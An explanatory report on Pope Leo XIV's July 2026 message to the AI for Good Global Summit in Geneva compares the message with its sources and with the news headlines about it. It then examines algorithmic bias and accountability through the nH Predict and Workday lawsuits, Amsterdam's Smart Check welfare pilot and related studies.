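# Pope Leo XIV's July 2026 message to the AI for Good Global Summit

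## What was sent to Geneva, and by whom?

On 8 July 2026 Archbishop Ettore Balestrero read a message on behalf of Pope Leo XIV to the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations conference on artificial intelligence at the Palexpo convention centre in Geneva. The message, signed by Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Pope's Secretary of State, has three paragraphs and about 240 words. In *Introductory Message to the Video Presentation of the Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Parolin greeted the participants, offered them the Holy See's "openness to dialogue", and recalled how the Pope came to write *Magnifica Humanitas*, a book-length letter on AI and the human person that the Vatican had released six weeks earlier. Parolin wrote that the Pope had listened to scientists, public officials, parents and teachers, and that troubling accounts of potential misuses of algorithms, and the loss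 of human agency (people's capacity to make decisions and answer for them), had also driven him to write.

### The Holy See and Vatican City State

People use "the Vatican" for two bodies, and both had representatives in Geneva that week. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, conducts diplomacy with states and is an observer at the United Nations, which lets its envoys attend and speak but not vote. Vatican City State is the small territory in Rome that the Pope rules, and it has its own administration, the Governorate.

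The Holy See and Vatican City State are distinct in international law but closely tied. *A Vatikáni Városállam nemzetközi jogi megítélése* (Margittay-Mészáros, 2025), a Hungarian study of the state's legal standing, explains that the Holy See holds sovereignty over the state and that the Pope represents the state in treaties through the Holy See's Secretariat of State. In 1935, for example, the Swiss government wanted to postpone a conference on European radio frequencies and needed the consent of every state that had signed the underlying convention. Vatican City State had signed it, but the Swiss sent their letter to the Holy See's ambassador in Bern.

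The message of July 2026 came from the Holy See. Balestrero is its Permanent Observer, in effect its ambassador, to the UN bodies in Geneva. He also represents the Holy See at the World Trade Organization and the International Organization for Migration, according to Vatican City State's *Artificial Intelligence, Data and the Human Person* (2026). Parolin heads the Secretariat of State, which handles the Pope's diplomacy. The text is in the third person because Parolin was writing as the Pope's senior official, to tell the participants what "the Holy Father" wished them to know.

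Parolin also signed the Pope's message to the previous year's summit, which Vatican City State's *Message from His Holiness Leo XIV* (2025) summarises, and sent another in the Pope's name to the head of the Chilean bishops' conference, the subject of Catholic Culture's *Papal message encourages wise, responsible reflection on AI*. His signature on the 2026 message therefore doesn't suggest coolness or special solemnity. The Vatican published the Geneva text as a message of the Pope, so "Pope Leo said" is a fair shorthand for it, although Parolin signed it.

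### The ITU and its week of meetings

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, organises the summit. Twenty states signed its first treaty in Paris in 1865, when it dealt with the telegraph. It now coordinates the world's use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets technical standards. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) gives its membership as 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations.

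The AI for Good Global Summit is the ITU's yearly event on AI, and the 2026 edition was the seventh. The ITU runs it with over 50 UN partners, and Switzerland co-hosts it. It includes policy sessions and working groups on standards, but much of it is closer to a trade fair with speeches than to a diplomatic conference. ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026) lists robots, brain-computer interfaces, a start-up competition and a film festival in the programme. The top sponsors were Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi.

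Two other meetings shared the convention centre's week, and it is easy to confuse the three.

| Meeting | Dates in July 2026 | Organisers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 6 and 7 | The UN General Assembly convened it; the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, led the coordination | Governments and others discuss rules for AI |
| AI for Good Global Summit | 7 to 10 | The ITU with over 50 UN partners and Switzerland | Showing what AI can do and spreading useful applications |
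| WSIS Forum | 6 to 10 | The ITU with UNESCO and the UN's development and trade bodies | Yearly UN meeting on digital development |

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) Forum is the oldest of the UN's open meetings on digital development, and in 2025 the General Assembly extended its mandate to 2035, as ITU's *From principles to practice* (2026) notes. The Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created for discussing AI rules, met for the first time in 2026 and closed the day before Balestrero spoke. Parolin addressed only the participants in the AI for Good summit.

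The summit began with demonstrations and workshops on 7 July, which the ITU called "Day Zero". The summit and the WSIS Forum held their formal opening ceremonies on 8 July, so the Vatican's accounts treat that date as the summit's first day.

The ITU put combined attendance at the summit and the WSIS Forum at over 12,000 people from 177 countries, up from over 11,000 people from 169 countries the year before. These are the organiser's own totals for a whole week of events, so they don't show how many people were in the hall for the message.

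### Magnifica Humanitas

An encyclical is a long teaching letter from a pope and one of the most authoritative papal documents. Popes have written more than 300 since the mid-eighteenth century, at first to guide the clergy. Starting with Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum* in 1891, which concerned the condition of workers in the industrial revolution, some have dealt with social questions and also addressed readers outside the Church. The Church usually dates its Social Doctrine, its teaching on society, the economy and politics, from *Rerum Novarum*.

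Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, Latin for "magnificent humanity", on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The Vatican released the encyclical, Leo's first, on 25 May. Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026) puts its length at 42,000 words. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Encyclical Letter* lists an introduction, five chapters and a conclusion. The first two chapters cover the development and principles of the Church's social teaching. The third is about technology and dominance, and the fourth is about truth, work and freedom at a time of rapid change. In the fifth, Leo contrasts a "culture of power" with a "civilization of love".

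Leo XIV had made the link to the earlier Leo two days after his election in May 2025, when he told the cardinals that the Church faced "another industrial revolution" and developments in AI that posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labor". The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* explains that the parallel had also influenced his choice of the name Leo. But he wrote in the encyclical that repeating the insights of 1891 would not be enough.

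### The order of events on 8 July

The Vatican published the message as an "Introductory Message to the Video Presentation" of the encyclical, a heading that does not quite fit the occasion. A reader who had only that page would assume Balestrero spoke just before a screening.

Balestrero read the message during the summit's opening ceremony, according to the Caritas in Veritate Foundation's *Holy See brings Magnifica Humanitas to the AI for Good Summit* (2026), the fullest account of the occasion. Later that day, the Holy See's mission in Geneva held a separate public conversation on the encyclical, with its own panel, on the summit's Center Stage. Nur Sulyna Abdullah, the ITU's chief of strategic planning, opened the conversation with a short video presenting the encyclical.

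Other records fit this order. The list of shots in the United Nations' *ITU / AI for Good Global Summit* (2026), a six-minute film of the day, has the message after speeches by the presidents of Rwanda, Estonia and Iceland, by Guy Ryder of the UN Secretary-General's office and by Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. The conversation on the encyclical comes later in the film. An edited film is weak evidence of sequence taken alone, since an editor can move clips around. The clock helps more. The Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, in *Vatikan wirkt mit beim KI-Gipfel in Genf*, was already reporting at 13:29 that someone had read the message in Geneva and that the Vatican had published it at the same time. The conversation was an afternoon event according to Vatican City State's *High-Level Conversation in Geneva on the Encyclical Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), and Christus Liberat's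 *AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (2026), a report by an organisation that attended, has it starting at 17:30. (Christus Liberat is less reliable on who took part: its list has the ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, where the other two accounts have Abdullah.)

Neither the foundation nor the Vatican explains the heading. Perhaps Parolin's office wrote the text to go with the video, and someone later added it to the opening ceremony without changing the heading. That would also explain why so much of this short message is about the encyclical's origins and so little is about the summit. This is a guess, and the text means the same whether or not it is right.

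### The delegation, and a date

Sister Raffaella Petrini led the Vatican's delegation to the week's meetings. She heads Vatican City State's administration as President of the Governorate and also presides over the Pontifical Commission for the state. Davide Giordano and Antonino Intersimone, both of the Governorate, came with her. Kathpress also named Paolo Benanti, the Pope's adviser on AI, as a participant.

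The Vatican's own reports describe this as a joint delegation of the Holy See and the Governorate, while the Caritas in Veritate Foundation calls it the delegation of Vatican City State to the WSIS meeting. The difference has some substance, because within two days the Pope's diplomats spoke for the Holy See at one meeting and Petrini, the head of the Governorate, spoke for the state at another. Petrini spoke on 9 July at a ministerial round table of the WSIS Forum, and the text in Vatican City State's *The WSIS Forum 2026 Ministerial Roundtable in Geneva* (2026) is a statement of the state. It is a separate document from the Pope's message, with a different author and audience.

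The state spoke in its own name because it, not the Holy See, is the member of the ITU. The Vatican's report on the opening describes it as "an ITU Member since 1932", but the ITU's *Member States* page lists 1 June 1929 for the Vatican.

Both dates mark real events. On 1 June 1929 Vatican City State joined the telegraph convention of 1875, then the basis of the International Telegraph Union, the ITU's predecessor. Strictly speaking, the state did not exist until noon on 7 June, when Italy and the Holy See exchanged their ratifications of the Lateran Pact, the treaty that created it. Margittay-Mészáros regards this as a very rare case in international law and argues that the coming state had a limited capacity to act six days before it was created because the Holy See, already a legal person and the holder of sovereignty, backed it.

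In 1932, the telegraph and radio conferences met side by side in Madrid, merged their two treaties into one and chose the name International Telecommunication Union, as ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Madrid, 1932)* recounts. Giuseppe Gianfranceschi, a Jesuit physicist who ran the Vatican's radio station, signed the new convention for Vatican City State on 9 December. The General Post Office's *International Telecommunication Convention* (1933), the British edition of the text, lists the state among the contracting governments. Under the convention's first article, the new union "replaces the Telegraph Union", so the Vatican was already a member and was signing a new charter. The 1932 date given by the Vatican is most likely the year of that signature, and the ITU's date of 1929 is the better one for the start of membership.

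## What does the message say, and what did the headlines add?

*Messaggio del Santo Padre Leone XIV* (Parolin, 2026), the Vatican bulletin that carries the official English text, contains no specific request to the summit's participants. Some Catholic outlets nevertheless reported in their headlines that Leo told the UN to confront the misuse of AI.

Parolin took most of his phrases from the encyclical and from the speech Leo gave when he presented it on 25 May 2026. Leo was much more forceful in both than Parolin was in Geneva, so a journalist who knew them could easily read Leo's earlier demands into the message, which partly explains what the headlines added.

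### The greeting and the offer

The first paragraph is mostly courtesy. In its one substantive sentence, Parolin said that AI raises major questions about humanity's future and offered participants the Holy See's "presence and openness to dialogue" at what he called an "epochal turning point".

The offer repeats a commitment from paragraph 2 of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which the Catholic blog Rorate Caeli (2026) reprinted. Leo called openness to dialogue "an integral part of the Church's vocation" there, and he gave a theological reason. He described the Church as a sign of people's communion with God and of the unity of the human race, and history as the place where the Gospel challenges human experience. On this view, the Church has to talk with the people around it to fulfil that vocation.

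Parolin left that reasoning out. Apart from the promise of prayers, the message has no religious content, presumably because he was writing for officials, engineers and business people of every religion and none. He also proposed no meeting, committee or subject for the dialogue, so the offer expresses an attitude but commits the Holy See to very little.

Leo XIV (2026), in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, had already used the phrase "epochal turning point" in May to describe the situation in 1891, the year of *Rerum Novarum*. He described that turning point as "menacing human dignity", then said that people today face "a transformation of similar magnitude, with perhaps even greater consequences". Parolin applied the phrase to the present, which the Pope's comparison allows, but left out the description of the turning point as menacing.

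The speech is the most likely source of Parolin's wording. It has the exact phrase, and it is the only document he cited in a footnote. His words about the "major questions of our time" also match a passage in which Leo was confident that people who differ could work out those questions together. But Parolin may not have borrowed from the speech at all, because Vatican officials have favoured the word "epochal" for AI since at least July 2025, when he wrote of an "epochal transformation" in his previous message to the summit. *Holy See* (de Carvalho, 2026) reported that Balestrero used the same expression on 7 July 2026.

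### How the encyclical came about

The second paragraph, which makes up 133 of the message's 242 words, is entirely about *Magnifica Humanitas*. Parolin began with the Pope's wish to talk with everyone alive today in order to find "new paths for the common good" and to promote "a dignified life for all". These words come from paragraph 2 of the encyclical, though Parolin didn't cite it. In Leo's original sentence, the Church looks for the new paths "together with" the people it talks to, which implies that it does not already have all the answers. He made a similar point in the May speech, saying that the Church has no technical answers to offer and doesn't want to displace the experts.

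Parolin then quoted a long passage from the speech in which Leo named the people he had listened to: scientists and engineers working on technologies that could relieve suffering, political leaders and officials who had kept looking for just rules, and parents and teachers worried about the young. Leo described them warmly, crediting the engineers with "sincere enthusiasm" and the officials with perseverance. Many people in the hall belonged to one of these groups, so they were hearing themselves praised.

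The next sentence, on misuse, is in Parolin's own words. He wrote that "troubling accounts of the potential misuses of algorithms" and "the loss of human agency in critical areas" had also driven the Pope to write. A reader might take the whole sentence for the Pope's words because it ends with a footnote to the speech, but it has no quotation marks, and neither "misuses" nor "human agency" occurs in the speech. Parolin was summarising a passage in which Leo was much more concrete, giving examples that included autonomous weapons and algorithms that keep people out of work.

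Parolin's summary is only a little milder than the original. He calls the misuses "potential", as something the Pope had heard might happen, but Leo himself had spoken of what algorithms "can" do. Parolin did not soften the second half of his sentence, which presents the loss of human agency as already under way and as part of what led Leo to write.

The original message is in English, and Parolin did not define "agency", which translators rendered differently. *El Papa León XIV pide a la ONU afrontar el mal uso*, in the Bogotá archdiocese's newspaper El Catolicismo, refers to the loss of people's capacity to decide. Kathpress used a German compound meaning something like sovereignty over one's actions. The Spanish is narrower, since a person can still be able to decide but lose the power to carry out the decision.

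He also stopped quoting just before the Pope's conclusion. In May, Leo had gone on to say that all this listening had left him with "a disturbing conviction" that AI needs to be "disarmed", by which he meant freed from purposes that make it an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death". Leo said he knew the word was strong and had chosen it because the moment needed words "capable of attracting attention". The Geneva message includes none of this. It also omits the last group Leo listed among those he had heard, people who have no voice when others make the decisions.

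### The good wishes

In the third paragraph, a single sentence of 25 words, Parolin wished the participants constructive and enriching discussions and assured them of the Pope's prayers in their efforts "to serve humanity".

Parolin put those last three words in quotation marks and gave no source. They do not occur in the May speech, which has only looser parallels, such as the hope that technical progress will learn "to serve human life". He may have been quoting his hosts. AI for Good's *About us* gives the platform's mission as "to unlock AI's potential to serve humanity". Quoting this would fit the sentence, which is about the participants' own efforts, and repeating a host's stated aim is a normal courtesy. But the phrase is so common that the match is weak evidence, and he could have taken it from some other Church document.

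If Parolin was referring to the ITU's slogan, he changed its subject from AI to the people at the summit, so that they are the ones who serve humanity. Nothing in the text shows that he intended this as a correction.

### "Confront AI misuse"

The boldest headline on the message was "Pope Leo XIV tells UN: Confront AI misuse to promote human dignity". Catholic World Report ran it above *Pope Leo XIV tells UN* (Adibuah, 2026), a report for EWTN News, an American Catholic news service. National Catholic Register published the same report under the same headline (*Pope Leo XIV Tells UN*, 2026), and a day later El Catolicismo ran a Spanish version from the news agency ACI Prensa. The three headlines therefore reflect one newsroom's interpretation.

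Parolin gave no such instruction. He addressed the participants in a summit, many of them from companies and universities, not the UN as a body. The closest he came to an instruction was wishing them good discussions. He mentioned misuse only as one of the reasons Leo wrote the encyclical. The word "dignity" does not appear. The closest phrase is "a dignified life for all", which Parolin spoke of promoting through dialogue. The headline writer combined the goal from one sentence with the problem from another and presented the result as an order.

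The article itself is more accurate than its headline. Adibuah opened by writing that the Pope had "again called for dialogue" while acknowledging serious concerns, and quoted the sentence on misuse accurately. The article ends with a different document, a statement by the Holy See's Geneva mission on human oversight of AI. Balestrero had issued it for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the separate UN meeting that ended on 7 July, but Adibuah placed it at the summit. That statement does contain demands, so the headline writer may have confused the two texts, as the article did to some extent.

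Most other outlets led with dialogue. The Vatican's own news service headed its story "It is important to dialogue with everyone to promote the common good". Abouna's *Pope on AI* (2026), from a Catholic site in Jordan, reproduces it, as does The Good Newsroom's *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026). Catholic Culture's *Holy See is open to dialogue on AI, papal message emphasizes* and Relevant Radio's *Pope Leo Encourages Dialogue on AI for the Common Good* also led with dialogue, as did The Catholic Herald, which wrote that the Pope "urges international dialogue". "Urges" is a little strong, since the message only offers an assurance of openness, but these headlines give its main point correctly. The official summaries are consistent with them. Vatican City State named the Holy See's presence and its openness to dialogue as the theme of the message.

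Headlines about dialogue did not guarantee accurate stories. Catholic Culture reported that Leo had listened to scientists and teachers but left out the misuses that had troubled him. Vatican News overstated them, attributing the encyclical partly to the negative effects that AI "has had on humans and society", where Parolin had written of potential misuses. Aleteia's *Vatican presents AI encyclical at Geneva summit* has a careful headline, but the story says Leo urges dialogue "to address the loss of human agency". Parolin did not connect the two, and the purpose he gave for dialogue was the common good. The Caritas in Veritate Foundation's short summary included both the offer of dialogue and the troubling accounts without inventing a link between them.

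There is still a case for the stronger reading. Parolin quoted two documents that contain many demands, and his footnote cites a speech in which the Pope said that decisions about technology "must never be separated from conscience and responsibility". Reporters had also used the verb before. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, a Catholic News Service report on the launch in May, describes Leo urging governments, technology leaders and society "to confront" AI before it weakens relationships and critical thinking. Parolin probably also hoped that the people who build and regulate AI would take misuse seriously, since he mentioned it to a room full of them.

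"Confront AI misuse" is a fair summary of what Leo wanted in 2026, but it is wrong as a report of the message he sent to Geneva on 8 July. Readers who saw only the headline had no way to know that.

### The message of the year before

In 2025, by contrast, a headline about the Pope making demands would have been accurate. Parolin (2025), in *Message of the Holy Father*, wrote to the same summit on Leo's behalf. That message was about twice as long as the 2026 one, and Balestrero read it aloud too. The two messages begin and end almost identically, with cordial greetings and the same description of the organisers at the start, and the Holy Father "willingly" assuring the participants of his prayers at the end. In 2026, Parolin's office seems to have started from the 2025 text and replaced the middle.

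| | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, without heading and signature | 502 words | 242 words |
| Occasion | The summit's AI Governance Day | The summit's opening ceremony |
| Main subject | What AI can and cannot do, and who is responsible for it | How the encyclical came about |
| Requests to participants | Seek "ethical clarity" and establish coordinated governance of AI | None beyond the wish for good discussions |
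| Aim of the participants' efforts | "the common good" | "to serve humanity" |

In the 2025 message, Parolin argued that AI can imitate parts of human reasoning and do particular tasks very fast, but "cannot replicate moral discernment" or form genuine relationships. He said the technology must therefore develop together with people's sense of responsibility. That responsibility begins with those who develop, manage and oversee AI systems, and users share it. He concluded that AI needs ethical management and "regulatory frameworks centered on the human person", which go beyond usefulness and efficiency. He also mentioned the ITU's 160th anniversary, the 2.6 billion people without access to communication technologies, and Saint Augustine's idea of peace as "the tranquility of order".

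Parolin ended by encouraging the participants, on the Pope's behalf, to seek "ethical clarity" and to set up coordinated local and global governance of AI, based on a shared recognition of human dignity and freedom. The Dialog's *Pope Leo XIV says artificial intelligence must have ethical management* (2025), another Catholic News Service report, led with these two requests. They were gentle, since Parolin only "encouraged" people and named no law, institution or deadline, but they did ask the audience to act on rules for AI. The 2026 message contains no such request, nor the word "governance".

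### Why the requests disappeared

The most plausible explanation for the difference is that by July 2026 the Pope had better places to make his demands, though any explanation is an inference from dates and circumstances. A year earlier he had been in office for two months and had not yet written an encyclical, so a message to the summit had to set out his position as well as greet people. In 2026 Parolin could simply refer to *Magnifica Humanitas*. On 7 July, the day before the message, Balestrero had also given the Holy See's views on rules to the Global Dialogue. According to de Carvalho, they included human oversight of every critical choice made by an automated system. Balestrero had little reason to repeat them the next day at a gathering that was partly a trade fair.

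The change of occasion supports the same conclusion. Vatican City State's *Prioritizing Human and Social Values in the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the earlier message as one sent to participants during AI Governance Day, when a request about governance was relevant. By 2026 the UN had a separate meeting on governance. And if Parolin's office did write the new message to accompany the video about the encyclical, the message only needed to explain briefly how the encyclical came about.

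This doesn't settle the matter, because Parolin could easily have added a sentence in favour of good rules. He may have thought of the text as a mere greeting, as Kathpress called it, though he made requests in the 2025 message, which was also a greeting and had the same opening and prayers.

Balestrero's statement of 7 July and Leo's own message in the autumn both count against a general softening of the Pope's position. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that on 30 October Leo posted a message on X to the governments due to meet in Geneva in November. He urged them to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and again used the word "disarmed". It is more plausible that the summit message was softened for its audience, which included the companies that build AI. Parolin may have chosen to offer to talk with them and leave the demands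 for governments.

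## Which misuses of algorithms does it refer to?

Parolin named no company, government or product in the Geneva message. His phrase "potential misuses of algorithms" is based on a more specific passage in Leo XIV's May speech. Besides autonomous weapons, the pope mentioned algorithms that can keep people from getting medical care, work and "security" because the data behind them are "tainted by prejudice and injustice".

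Leo named no cases either. Healthcare and employment are clear enough, but "security" could mean protection from crime or social security for people with no income. Both readings match actual uses of algorithms, since police forces and benefit offices have used them to choose whom to investigate.

"Misuse" is a slightly odd word for this kind of harm because it suggests that someone used a good tool for a bad purpose. An employer can use screening software exactly as the vendor intended and still shut out people who could do the job. Leo's account in the encyclical fits such cases better than Parolin's summary does.

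### Paragraphs 101 to 105

In paragraphs 101 to 105 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo raises concerns about institutions handing decisions about people's lives to automated systems. He says these systems can continue old prejudices while appearing neutral, that the people affected often can't find out how a system reached its result, and that nobody may be accountable when the result is wrong.

Only the complaint about prejudice concerns the quality of the decisions. A perfectly unbiased system could still be opaque, and its owner could still leave nobody in charge of correcting its mistakes. So an engineer who removed all the bias from a benefits algorithm would have met only part of Leo's objection. (He also had reasons, which come from his idea of human dignity, for wanting people to make some decisions however accurate the machines are.)

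In this complaint, accountability means being able to identify who must justify a decision, correct it and repair the harm. For an automated decision, that could often be the company that built the model, the one that bought it, the manager who chose the settings or the employee who clicked "reject". Each can blame another, and each may be partly right.

### How a refusal comes about

Suppose a health insurer wants to offer home nursing to the patients who need it most. Its engineers use the records of past patients as training data, from which a statistical model learns patterns. The records don't measure need directly, so the engineers choose a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with need. Past medical bills are a tempting choice because every insurer has them and sicker people usually have higher bills.

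The model then gives each new patient a score, in this case the predicted cost of their care next year. A manager sets a threshold, and patients who score below it are refused but can appeal.

Now suppose there are two equally healthy groups of 100 patients. In each group, 20 patients have one serious condition, 20 have two, and so on up to five. Patients in group A live near good clinics and run up $2,000 a year in bills for each condition. Patients in group B live further away, see doctors less often and run up only $1,500 for each. The insurer wants to help everyone with three or more conditions, so the manager sets the threshold at $6,000, the yearly bill for a group A patient with three.

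| Serious conditions | Patients in each group | Score in group A | Result | Score in group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $2,000 | Refused | $1,500 | Refused |
| 2 | 20 | $4,000 | Refused | $3,000 | Refused |
| 3 | 20 | $6,000 | Approved | $4,500 | Refused |
| 4 | 20 | $8,000 | Approved | $6,000 | Approved |
| 5 | 20 | $10,000 | Approved | $7,500 | Approved |

The insurer refuses 40 patients in group A and 60 in group B, although the two groups are equally ill. All 20 extra refusals are wrong by the insurer's own standard. The model's inputs do not include a patient's group, and its cost predictions are exactly right, so checking their accuracy would not reveal the mistake of treating cost as need.

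An appeal is a weak remedy here. A patient in group B with three conditions receives a letter with a decision and perhaps a score, but can't see that a patient in group A with the same illnesses got the nursing. If two of the 20 appeal and both win, the insurer will have reversed every refusal that anyone challenged, but 18 people will still go without care.

Something very close to this happened in American hospitals that used a commercial program to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. It ranked patients by their predicted costs. Black patients had cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of poorer access to care, so the program ranked Black patients as healthier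 than they were. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In hiring and policing, the proxy is often an earlier human decision, such as whom a firm employed or whom the police stopped. A model that learns to predict those decisions also learns whatever prejudice went into them. Retraining may not correct this, because an employer never finds out how well rejected applicants would have worked, so the new data again covers only the people the employer accepted.

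### Care after hospital

The best-known lawsuit over an American insurer's algorithm concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient leaving hospital with records of earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it had used a flawed program to deny care to older people with Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance for the elderly. Payerchin reported that month, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, that the complaint could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

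UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage. It says the program is a guide that helps staff and families plan a patient's care, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the company in March 2026 to hand over documents about nH Predict. In these rulings, neither judge found that the program had wrongly deprived anyone of care. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) still described the dispute as ongoing at the end of September.

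People repeat a 90% "error rate" for this case, and the figure circulated on social media again in September 2026 as breaking news. It comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that UnitedHealth reversed more than 90% of claim denials when patients appealed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Even if both figures are right, they don't show that 90% of the denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. In the example above, the insurer reversed every refusal that patients challenged, but only 20 of its 100 refusals were mistakes.

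High reversal rates also occur where nobody has blamed nH Predict. The research organisation KFF found, in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance and won, at least in part, in 81.7% of those appeals. So the plaintiffs' similar figure for advance refusals, more than 80%, can't by itself show that an algorithm was to blame.

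The lawsuit already supports Leo's complaint about opacity. The plaintiffs sued in November 2023 and needed a court order more than two years later to get internal documents about the program. An injured patient who receives a refusal letter has much less chance of finding out how the program works.

### Applications for jobs

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its hiring software and was rejected each time. Some rejections arrived within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). His lawyers suspect no human had read those applications.

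One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application, compares them and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, so that it learns to favour similar applicants. They say that Morehouse College, a historically Black college in Atlanta listed on Mobley's CV, could have acted as a proxy for race. Workday disputes the claim about training and says that its tools assess qualifications.

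Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the case proceed on "disparate impact", a legal theory under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected group much more than others. In May 2025 she allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants over 40, who could then join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) uses a test that she described as close to plausibility, which looks mainly at what the plaintiffs allege, so it is not a finding against Workday. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity.

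Lin did reject one of Workday's arguments, and her reasoning bears on human agency. The company said it doesn't recommend or screen out applicants, apparently because its software can't reject anyone without some participation by the employer. She answered that the plaintiffs' theory covered more than automatic rejection. Under that theory, the software need only take part in the decision by recommending some candidates and holding back others.

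In June 2026, a judge let claims under California law continue in the case against Workday, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. In September the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

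Workday's filings contain the strongest objections to the case so far. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises them. The company argues that for most of those 15,000 people there is no evidence that its AI scored them at all. It says that applicants reported the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, since the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. These are a defendant's arguments, but the comparison between employers is the right kind of evidence. If the software were doing the damage, one would expect applicants to do worse where it was on. (Their own reports are a crude way to measure this, and a proper comparison would need the employers' data.)

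A long run of rejections is weak evidence of bias. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) cites Workday's filings, which count 1.1 billion rejected applications over the period of the lawsuit. Most of these applicants would have been rejected whatever software the employer used, but at that scale even a small bias would affect many of them.

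The dispute also shows how hard it can be to hold anyone responsible. Workday says that it is a vendor that made none of the decisions, and that its customers choose which features to use and whom to reject. The plaintiffs say those customers delegated some of those decisions to Workday. An applicant who can't tell whether the AI was turned on can't know whether to blame Workday or the employer.

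### Welfare in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's experiment with welfare applications is in some ways more informative than either lawsuit because the city tried hard to avoid these harms and measured the results. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) described it in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

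The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out benefit applications for closer review before payment. The developers trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but the developers excluded nationality, gender and age. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and they consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients. The council objected to the whole idea.

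The model did not use nationality as an input, but in tests it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers then reweighted the cases in the training data, which largely removed the gap in tests.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. It was still biased, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam ended the project that November without adopting Smart Check for regular use.

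A single pilot with one model is too little to prove that fair welfare algorithms are impossible, but it does show that a fair result in tests may not last when the applicants change. Amsterdam also behaved well by publishing enough for outsiders to examine the model, and its officials stopped an expensive project they could have defended.

No court ruled on Smart Check, but the District Court of The Hague had ruled in 2020 on SyRI, a Dutch national system that combined government records to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because neither the public nor the judges could adequately check how the system worked. It saw a risk of discrimination but did not find that SyRI had discriminated. SyRI is the only one of these cases with a final judgment against a system's legal basis.

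### The bias of people

People discriminated long before computers were involved in decisions, though Leo's message could give the impression that computers introduced the prejudice. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. CVs with typically white names received 50% more calls from employers than equally good ones with typically Black names. An algorithm that halved this gap would still be biased, but many applicants would be better off with it.

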